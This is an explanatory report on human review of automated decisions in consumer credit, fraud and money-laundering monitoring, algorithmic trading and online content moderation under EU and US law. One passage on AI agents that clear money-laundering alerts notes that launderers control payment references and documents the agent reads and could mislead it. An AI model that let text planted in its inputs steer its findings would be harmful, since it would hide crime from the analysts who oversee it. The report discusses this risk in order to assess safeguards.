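### Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive

The new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers rights against the lender itself. It covers credit of up to €100,000, including loans below €200 and most "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). Under Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), from the European Parliament and Council, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can:

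- request and obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- put their own point of view to the lender;
- request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The most important word in Article 18(8) is "involves", because it means the article still applies when a lender avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who is meaningfully involved. Arroyo Amayuelas (2024), in *A Third Directive on Consumer Credit*, reads the article as covering both an online platform that decides without staff and a traditional bank whose employee relies on an agency's score. She also points out that the right does not depend on a refusal, so someone who got a smaller loan than they asked for could use it too.

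If the lender refuses, Article 18(9) requires it to tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment was automated, the notice must include that fact, the applicant's right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

The reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy, because a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. The directive's preamble adds that a review need not lead to credit. Arroyo Amayuelas argues that a person who passes the review should be entitled to the loan on the terms other creditworthy customers get, but Article 18 contains no such rule. It also sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to be senior to, or independent of, whoever made the first decision.

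The AI Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains. The Act's oversight rules will therefore cover it from December 2027, which should eventually make the reviewer's job easier.

### Which countries apply the new right

Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law and had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the European Commission gave 16 countries that had missed the first deadline two months to finish, the last step before it can take them to court. They were Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission had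 sent first warnings to 23 countries in January.

A country can be on the list even if it has acted. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* (2026), a tracker last updated in February, recorded that France had fully transposed the directive in September 2025, but the Commission still considered France's notification incomplete a year later.

The new rules took effect on time in Finland, where lenders must now generally check that a customer can repay even interest-free credit, according to Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026). Austria implemented them through its Consumer Credit Act. In its statement *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retailers' association Handelsverband welcomed the protection against excessive debt but warned of high administrative costs. Italy has passed its law but allows lenders a period to adapt, which may depend on further rules from the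 Bank of Italy, according to Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026). Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports that Spain missed the November date.

A directive binds governments, and a consumer generally cannot rely on it directly against a private lender. The GDPR applies without national legislation, so a borrower in Spain refused by software alone can already ask for human intervention. But if a bank employee was meaningfully involved in the refusal, that right does not apply, and the borrower cannot use Article 18(8) until Spain passes its reform.

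### The United States: reasons without a reviewer

American law entitles refused applicants to reasons but not to review by a person. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but it can give a reason such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" if that is true.

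A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender used a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. SCHUFA took a similar position, which the CJEU rejected. This position does less harm in the US because the lender must supply the reasons itself.

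In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, proposed changes to it. The main change would end the regulation's use against *disparate impact*, meaning policies that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification. Lenders would still have to give reasons for a refusal, and those reasons would matter more to applicants, who would have fewer ways to challenge a model through its overall results.

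### One refusal in two countries

Suppose a self-employed translator applies for a €5,000 loan. Her credit file contains an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone with the same name, and her income fell last year while she was on parental leave. The model estimates her chance of default at 14%, and the lender's cut-off is 11%.

In Finland, the lender tells her in the refusal that the assessment was automated and how to contest it. She asks for an explanation and learns that the bill and the fall in income counted against her, and that without the bill her estimated risk would have been 9%. She sends proof that the debt is not hers, along with her new contracts. An employee has to review both the assessment and the refusal. Without the bill, her estimated risk is below the cut-off, and the lender can approve the loan.

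In Ohio, she would receive a notice citing a delinquent debt and insufficient income. She could get her credit report and dispute the bill with the credit agency. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete or correct an entry it cannot verify. Then she could apply again. The lender has no duty to reopen the first application, although some American lenders reconsider refusals by phone.

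The difference is greater if the bill is really hers and only the parental leave is unusual. The report is then accurate, so disputing it achieves nothing. The Ohio lender does not have to listen to her explanation, whereas the Finnish lender does. But the Finnish reviewer may still decide that she is unlikely to repay.

### Whether a person improves the decision

The strongest argument for review is that errors in credit files are common and the applicant is often the only person who can spot them. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on a study in which 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute, and for about one in 20 the corrections changed a credit score by more than 25 points. Most errors therefore made little difference, but even a small share of all consumers is many people. Fixing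 an error also requires little discretion, because the reviewer can correct the entry and run the same model again.

Unusual circumstances require judgement because a model trained on past borrowers may have few examples of, say, translators returning from parental leave, while a person can read the applicant's contracts. Defenders of review also value being heard for its own sake, even if the refusal stands, though a hearing would be worth little if the reviewer never changed a decision.

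Critics reply that discretion lets prejudice and inconsistency back in. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) tested this at a high-cost British lender that assigned applications to its loan examiners more or less at random. Some examiners were stricter than others, which made it possible to estimate how profitable borderline applicants from each group were. If examiners had treated everyone alike, those applicants should have been equally profitable across groups. Borderline applicants who were immigrants or older were more profitable in the long run, so examiners had held them to a higher standard. The gap disappeared on the short-term measure the company used to judge its examiners. The bias seems to have come from what the company rewarded, and a lender that rewards reviewers for avoiding defaults could recreate it.

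Software can also discriminate. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied US mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies bear the risk of default and charge for it according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, so a lender has no credit-risk reason to charge different rates to borrowers who match on both. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more than others who matched them. A 2019 draft put the gap at 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage.

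That draft also reported that online lenders using algorithms discriminated 40% less than lenders who met customers in person, a figure that supporters of automation often repeat. But the published version found similar gaps at both kinds of lender on these mortgages, and smaller gaps at online lenders only for some government-insured loans.

Better evidence for automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's pandemic loans to small businesses. Lenders bore no credit risk but chose which firms to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. Part of the reason was that automation made small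 loans worthwhile, so removing prejudiced staff from the process does not explain the whole increase.

Language models have shown a more direct bias. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave models real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions closed the approval gap. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and no lender could lawfully use race this way, but a lender that drafts its reviews with a language model would need to run the same test.

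Neither people nor algorithms are reliably fairer, and the fairness of a review depends much on what the reviewer is allowed to do. A reviewer who only corrects data and reruns the score has little room for prejudice, but one who can override the score has more. A lender can check for prejudice in overrides by comparing, across groups, how often reviewers overturn refusals and how well the borrowers they approve later repay.

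Few figures show how often reconsideration changes the result. Britain's large banks set up an appeals process for small businesses in 2011, and in its first year they overturned about 40% of the refusals that businesses appealed. That rate can't be generalised to all refusals, because firms with a good case were more likely to appeal, or to automated refusals, because bank staff had made many of the original decisions. Consumers have had the right in Article 18(8) only since November 2026. The article does not require lenders to publish how many reviews they carry out or how many succeed, so national regulators will have to ask for the numbers.

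## Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks use similar software to detect fraud and money laundering, which means disguising criminal money as legitimate income. Human review comes at different points in the two processes because a bank has seconds to stop a fraudulent payment but weeks to report a suspicious customer. Unlike a refused borrower in the EU, a customer suspected of money laundering usually cannot ask for a person to review the decision, because the bank is not allowed to reveal its suspicion.

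### Blocking a payment and investigating a customer

When someone pays by card, the bank's software scores the payment for fraud risk in a fraction of a second, using details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the customer's usual spending. It approves the payment, declines it or asks for more proof of identity. No analyst could take part in a decision that fast, so a person reviews a declined payment later, often because the customer has complained.

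The first person to check the decision is often the customer, who gets a text message asking whether the payment was genuine. This works well against a thief with a stolen card number, but badly if a criminal has persuaded the customer to make the payment, because the customer will confirm it. An analyst who phones the customer may do better, if there is time. Instant transfers in the euro area must arrive within ten seconds, so a bank with doubts has to reject the payment or let it through. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

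Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that logs of fraud alerts and review decisions may become evidence of what an American bank knew before it released a suspect payment.

Money-laundering software looks for patterns over days or months. For example, an account may receive dozens of small transfers and send the total abroad the same evening. The software raises an alert, which usually goes through three steps:

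1. Triage. An analyst looks for an obvious innocent explanation and closes the alert if there is one.
2. Investigation. An investigator compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer, such as their job, income and usual contacts.
3. Reporting. If suspicion remains, the bank sends a report to the national financial intelligence unit, a public body that analyses such reports for the police and other authorities. American banks file *suspicious activity reports* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

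Banks also learn more from their mistakes in detecting fraud than in detecting money laundering. Victims usually notice missing money, so within weeks the bank learns of many frauds it missed. Nobody complains about laundering that the bank missed, and the bank rarely hears whether a report of suspected laundering was right. Banks therefore train laundering models largely on what earlier analysts thought was suspicious, including their mistakes.

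### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 0.1% are illicit. Its software flags 90% of the illicit ones and 1% of the legitimate ones. It raises 900 true alerts from the 1,000 illicit transactions and 9,990 false alerts from the 999,000 legitimate ones. Only about 8% of the 10,890 alerts are real, even though the software classifies 99% of all transactions correctly. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, analysts spend 3,630 hours on them, including 3,330 on legitimate transactions.

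In general, if *p* is the share of transactions that are illicit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Because *p* is so small, the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. Catching every illicit transaction would raise that share only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. But a bank that cuts the rate just by raising the alert threshold will usually miss more crime, so it needs better data or a better model.

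Published figures for large American banks are lower still. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, reported in 2018 that the banks in its survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of the reports. These figures do not measure false positives exactly, because an analyst can wrongly close an alert and law enforcement can use a report without contacting the bank.

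A narrower search can achieve a much higher yield, the share of alerts that prove worthwhile. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. During a month at a live operation with three analysts, the yield rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%. The software in the worked example would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% to reach that yield.

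The new system also found mules that the rules had missed. But the test lasted only one month, and yield does not measure how many mules both systems missed. A language model wrote an explanation of each alert for the analysts, who said this made triage easier. The explanations may also have made them more likely to agree that an alert was real.

### What EU law requires a person to decide

The AI Act's oversight rules will not apply to most software that flags fraud or money laundering. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection, which might otherwise count as assessing a person's finances. The preamble adds that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not be high-risk. One reason to treat fraud detection differently is that banks already have legal duties to monitor payments. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose,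 so it would not cover a lender that used a fraud score to judge whether someone could repay a loan. The credit category does not cover money-laundering monitoring, because such monitoring does not assess creditworthiness.

A separate law fills part of the gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, applies from 10 July 2027 to banks and many other businesses. Article 76(5) allows them to use automated decisions, including those made with AI, on these conditions:

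- The system may use only data that the business obtained through its customer checks.
- A decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone, or to raise or lower the level of checks must be subject to "meaningful human intervention".
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion.

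The second condition covers favourable decisions as well as refusals, unlike many of the American rules on health insurance. This could be expensive for online banks, which often open accounts within minutes. A bank that accepts 5,000 customers a day and spends five minutes on each would need about 417 hours of staff time a day. It could not limit review to doubtful applicants, because the requirement covers "any decision" of the listed kinds. Article 76 does not define "meaningful", so banks do not yet know how much checking will be enough.

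The exception for reports follows from Article 73 of the regulation, which forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported, or even that the bank is checking their transactions for suspicious activity. A launderer who found out could move the money or destroy evidence.

The secrecy also affects innocent people. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a van and pays €18,000 in cash into an account that normally receives card payments. The software raises an alert, and the analyst, who does not know about the van, reports the deposit. If the shopkeeper then tries to transfer the money and the bank still suspects that it is criminal, the bank must hold the transfer. After filing the report, the bank can let the transfer go ahead if it has assessed the risks and received no contrary instruction within three working days. The shopkeeper sees only an unexplained delay. A receipt for the van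 could settle the matter, but the shopkeeper does not know it is needed unless the bank asks about the money in its routine checks.

If the bank later closes the account, the shopkeeper can challenge the closure. But the bank must explain its decision without mentioning the report, so the shopkeeper may argue against the wrong reason. Review on request cannot correct a mistaken report, because only the bank and the authorities know about it. An analyst's review before the bank files is the last good chance to prevent the mistake.

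Article 76(5) does not list filing a report among the decisions that need human intervention. Article 69 makes a named compliance officer responsible for sending reports but does not require the officer to investigate each one personally. Neither article requires a person to look at every alert that software closes. Customer rights would not address wrongly closed alerts, because these do not harm the customer.

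The regulation does make such errors easier to find later. A bank must record each assessment of a possibly suspicious transaction, including the information it considered and the result, whether or not it files a report, and must generally keep the record for five years. Groups of businesses that share information about risky customers may share AI-generated information only if the process that generated it had adequate human oversight. Without that oversight, one bank's mistake could cause someone to lose accounts at several others.

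### Automatic reports in the United States

American banks must generally report transactions of at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect certain kinds of illegal activity. They have 30 days to report after detecting the relevant facts, or up to 60 if they have not identified a suspect. Normally an investigator decides whether to report, but a regulator has let a bank's software file reports of one common offence without an investigator's decision.

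That offence is *structuring*, which means splitting a large sum of cash into smaller deposits to avoid a bank report. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so someone with $27,000 might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addresses a bank's plan to report such cases without a manual investigation. The software would identify the pattern, fill in the form and write the account of what happened.

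The OCC approved the plan under its own rules, with several limits. An investigator still takes the case if the customer has triggered another kind of alert, has been the subject of an earlier report, or has sent money to or received it from certain high-risk countries around the same time. If any alert follows within 90 days, staff review the old and new transactions. A law enforcement request for the underlying data also triggers an investigation. Staff check a sample of the reports after filing and correct any that are incomplete.

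The OCC reasoned that reporting structuring takes little judgement, because the size and timing of deposits can be grounds for suspicion on their own. Reporting a transaction that merely looks unusual for a customer takes more, because the bank has to examine the facts for a reasonable explanation. The OCC's reasoning does not support automating those reports.

The drawback of automatic filing is that the authorities may receive reports on people whom an investigator would have cleared. Structuring alerts can have innocent explanations too. For example, a restaurant might take in about $9,000 a day in cash and deposit it every evening. The OCC acknowledged that a manual investigation can rebut the suspicion. People who are wrongly reported cannot object, because American law keeps the reports secret.

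More recent guidance is meant to reduce unhelpful reports. In October 2025, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators, explained that transactions near $10,000 do not require a report on their own. The bank must also have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash reporting rule. The document left the OCC's letter in place. A Treasury official said reports should help law enforcement without "overwhelming the system with noise", according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025).

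The guidance also removes some manual work that many banks had thought was required. After filing a report, a bank need not separately review whether the activity has continued if its normal monitoring is reasonably designed to catch it. If the software raises no alert for structuring, staff do not have to search for it by hand, as an official of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) explained to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

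American banks also don't have to document a decision *not* to file a suspicious activity report, as the coming EU rule will require. This matters more as software closes more alerts, because nobody can later check whether the software was right without a record of why it closed an alert. An American bank that wants to check will have to keep those records voluntarily.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. It encourages banks to use machine learning and generative AI but would not require them to, and it promises that responsible experiments will not by themselves increase the risk of enforcement. Once a bank had set up its programme properly, regulators could take major action over how it ran the programme only for significant or systemic failures. FinCEN says such failures could include monitoring that misses large volumes of transactions.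 A few alerts that software wrongly closed probably would not qualify. Comments closed on 9 June, and the accounting firm BDO still listed the rule as a proposal at that time. Banks would have 12 months to prepare once FinCEN finalised the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

### Model risk guidance and the exclusion of AI agents

Banks also have guidance on checking the software itself to manage *model risk*, the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April 2026, covers testing models before use, validating them and monitoring their results. It replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, and is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

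The guidance covers statistical models that score transactions, but not fixed rules, such as one that flags every transfer over a set amount. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". A large bank that uses an AI agent to close alerts therefore lacks the detailed guidance it has for the statistical model that raises them.

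Banks still need controls for agents, even though the guidance excludes them. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, points out that a footnote tells banks to rely on their own risk management for tools outside the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but regulators can still criticise a bank if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law, according to KPMG. The three agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. FinCEN has suggested that model risk guidance may be too burdensome for money-laundering controls and poorly suited to them.

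### AI agents that clear alerts

An AI agent can do much of an analyst's research. *AMLBench* (2026), a test based on real cryptocurrency incidents, includes an agent that is given some clues and a period to investigate. A language model chooses searches one at a time, reading each result before deciding what to look at next, until it submits its findings. An agent at a bank could similarly check a customer's past transactions and stated occupation, then recommend whether to close the alert.

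The amount of human review depends on what the bank lets the agent do with its findings. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports for investigators to review and revise. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes one that recommends what to do with an alert, cites its evidence and identifies missing facts that would change the recommendation. The analyst then has something specific to check, such as whether a large payment came from a house sale. In both systems, people remain responsible for the outcome. An agent that closes alerts on its own saves much more time, but nobody sees the cases it gets wrong.

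Published research offers little evidence on how often that happens. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review, found that current tests largely leave out human analysts and deliberate attempts to fool the system. The evaluation of one agent that investigates credit card fraud covered 500 investigations and concentrated on whether the agent recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently. It did not examine whether the agent's confidence matched its accuracy or whether a criminal could mislead it. The second omission is serious because launderers control some of what an agent reads, including payment references and the documents they send the bank.

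Suppose an agent examines the 10,890 alerts in the earlier example and closes 80% of the false ones, but also 5% of the real ones. Analysts are left with 2,853 alerts, of which 30% are real, and their work falls from 3,630 hours to 951. But the agent has closed 45 real alerts, and the monitoring software had already missed 100 illicit transactions, so the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 85.5%.

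To look for these errors, the bank can have analysts re-examine a random sample of the closed alerts. Only 45 of the 8,037 are real cases, or about one in 180, so analysts who checked 100 alerts would have a 57% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 530, which would take about 180 of the roughly 2,700 hours saved. This assumes that they recognise every real case. They should reach their own conclusion about each alert before seeing the agent's.

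Banks already do something similar with alert thresholds. In *below-the-line testing*, analysts examine a sample of transactions that scored just too low to trigger an alert. If many are suspicious, the threshold is too high. Reviewers can apply the same idea to an agent by sampling more heavily from the alerts it was unsure about closing. This finds more errors per hour of review but does not replace the random sample.

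The law gives banks limited guidance on how much to delegate to AI. In its letter on structuring, the OCC interpreted the reporting test as requiring more scrutiny and judgement for complex or high-risk transactions. The letter concerned filing reports, not closing alerts, but by the same reasoning a bank would find it hard to defend letting an AI agent close complex cases alone.

### Automated trading

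Trading software can send thousands of orders in the time it takes a person to read one. Regulators therefore require automatic limits, human supervision and a way to stop the software, rather than human approval of each order.

EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to use the following controls:

- Limits before the order. The software must block or cancel orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and limit how many messages it sends.
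- A limit on repetition. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Monitoring. The trader in charge and a separate risk control function must watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- A kill function. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

A firm can override a block on a particular order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorise it, so human review applies to the few orders that the automatic limits stop. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule similarly requires brokers to have automatic checks that stop mistaken orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits.

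In August 2012, a faulty software update caused the American trading firm Knight Capital's system to send more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

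A warning does not help much if a person can dismiss it unread. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader saw a pop-up containing 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could override all the warnings without scrolling down. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024 and found that it had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order.

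## Content moderation: removals and appeals

Online platforms usually act before hearing objections, as banks do when they block card payments. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, lets software remove a post without anyone looking at it. People become involved when the user complains, but lawyers disagree about whether a person has to examine the post.

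### From upload to appeal

Suppose a news outlet uploads a video of a political speech to Facebook. The video can go through five steps:

1. Matching. Software turns the video into a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known banned files, such as terrorist propaganda.
2. Scoring. If nothing matches, a classifier estimates how likely the video is to break each of the platform's rules. Some platforms use language models for this, because they can read a written rule and apply it to a post.
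3. Removal or review. The platform automatically removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores and sends some of the rest to moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks its queue by how serious the violation would be, how likely it is and how fast the post is spreading.
4. Notice. The platform tells the user what it has done and why.
5. Appeal. The user can complain to the platform, then to an independent dispute body or a court.

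In May 2023 a news outlet in Pakistan posted a video in which a politician called for the hanging of public officials, including himself. Meta's systems flagged it 45 times, and two moderators disagreed about whether it broke the rule against inciting violence. The video then got a level of review that few posts receive. Meta's policy experts decided to leave it up, and the Oversight Board, a panel Meta set up to hear difficult cases, agreed.

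The DSA regulates notice and appeal most closely. Under Article 17, the notice must state the reasons for the decision, the law or platform rule behind it, whether the platform used automation and how to appeal. Spam is largely exempt. Article 20, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. They can challenge removals, reduced visibility, account suspensions and limits on earning money from posts. Someone who reported a post can also challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. The smallest companies are generally exempt from Article 20.

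If the complaint fails, the user can go to one of eleven certified dispute bodies, all currently free for users. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that the platform pays whether it wins or loses, and argues that the fees reward these bodies for handling many cases rather than for deciding them well.

### How much software decides, and how often it is wrong

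Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026, it held about 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, and platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

That figure is a poor guide to social media because Google Shopping alone accounts for most of the database, and almost all of its entries are product listings, according to an analysis by Maynard. In the second half of 2025, software on TikTok acted without human review on 93.8% of the content found to break the rules, the trade publication Global Dating Insights reports. The labels also don't show how carefully people reviewed the remaining cases, since a decision counts as partly human even if a moderator agrees with the software after two seconds.

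Article 15 requires platforms to regularly publish indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate. TikTok says later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta's percentage is so small because it is a share of all posts on the two platforms, the vast majority of which nobody would consider removing. The error rate is far higher as a share of removals. *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts Meta's precision, the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta counted at least 52.7 million wrongful removals across the two platforms that quarter, or about 573,000 a day.

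These error rates also leave out posts the software should have removed but didn't. Meta reports that its weekly mistakes have fallen by more than 90% since January 2025, when it decided to restrict less speech. A platform can cut wrongful removals by removing less, so the number is informative only alongside an estimate of *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta says prevalence has mostly held steady.

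Measured prevalence depends on human labels, though. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work.

### What appeals reveal

Users have appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA gave them the right, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the reports of the largest platforms and finds that they reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, at least in part. The rates vary enormously:

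| Service | Complaints decided | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

The reversal rate can be high even when the error rate is low, because people are more likely to appeal when the platform is wrong. Suppose software removes 10 million posts and 2.4% of the removals are mistakes, as TikTok's accuracy figure implies. If users appeal half of the 240,000 mistaken removals but only 1.5% of the correct ones, the platform gets about 266,000 appeals and should reverse 45% of them.

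TikTok's totals are harder to reconcile with an error rate of 2.4%. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the half-year. At that rate, it would have had to make about 300 million decisions to produce that many mistakes, even if everyone with a good case had complained. TikTok (2025) reported removing only 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of the year, although its later report also counts comments. Part of the explanation may be that complaints also cover account bans, moderators' decisions and refusals to act on a report, none of which count towards the accuracy of automated removals.

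YouTube's low rate is just as ambiguous, because its first decisions may be better or it may be less willing to admit mistakes. It also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the same half-year, which could discourage people with good cases.

People who report illegal posts seem to succeed less often than people who want a post restored. Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by the German organisation HateAid in a question to the Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. HateAid's complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

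Independent bodies side with users more often than platforms do. Maynard finds that 85.5% of the disputes these bodies decided in late 2025 went against the platform. This figure is misleading, and the main reason it is so high may be that platforms often do not send the evidence. In the year to March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled for the user in 88% of its decisions, but in most of those cases it had never seen the content and ruled by default. Where it could examine the post, it overturned 59% of platform decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

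Even the 59% figure does not measure how often platforms are wrong, because the body reviewed fewer than 3,000 cases, all from people determined enough to go outside the platform. About one internal complaint in 3,000 leads to an outside dispute.

### Whether a person must examine each complaint

None of these figures show whether a person or software reconsidered the decision. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely" by automated means. Does a person have to look at each complaint, or can staff supervise software that decides them?

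In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue for supervision of the process, which staff can provide without examining every case. Recital 58, part of the DSA's preamble, supports this view because under it complaint-handling "systems" that use automated means should be subject to human review, with no mention of such review for individual complaints. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, by contrast, requires human review of "decisions" to remove or block uploads that users have complained about, so lawmakers could have written the same stricter rule into the DSA.

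The argument for involving a person in every complaint starts with Article 20(6), which regulates the reasoned decision each complainant must receive. If software alone reads and rejects a complaint, that decision looks solely automated, however well someone supervises the system. If supervising the system were enough, the words "not solely" would add very little to the requirement of supervision. They also resemble Article 22 of the GDPR, under which general oversight of a system does not make its individual decisions human. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) takes the stricter view that staff must review complaints.

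The stricter reading fits the article's wording better, because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot remove one of its conditions. But that reading does not specify how long the person must spend, and Griffin and Stallman's practical objection is strongest on this point. They argue that moderators with quotas would mostly approve what the software had decided. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid team of experts who study representative samples and correct the system's recurring mistakes. They make an exception for people who lose a whole account, who they think should generally be able to talk to a human.

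The figures for late 2025 weaken Griffin and Stallman's further argument that there are too many complaints to examine. At two minutes each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 1,500 people working full time for the half-year. At ten minutes each, they would take about 7,500 people. Griffin and Stallman say Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators worldwide. Cost would be a bigger obstacle if platforms offered the same human review outside the EU, or if the promise of it encouraged many more people to complain.

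The GDPR may entitle some users to human review regardless of how courts read Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had made an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when its software restricted the visibility of a user's account. According to the legal site Mondaq, draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that removing content or suspending an account may also count as such a decision. The law firm BCLP reads the draft as covering cases in which a human draws strongly on the software's recommendation. The industry association Bitkom (2025) objected that most proactive removals do not affect people seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

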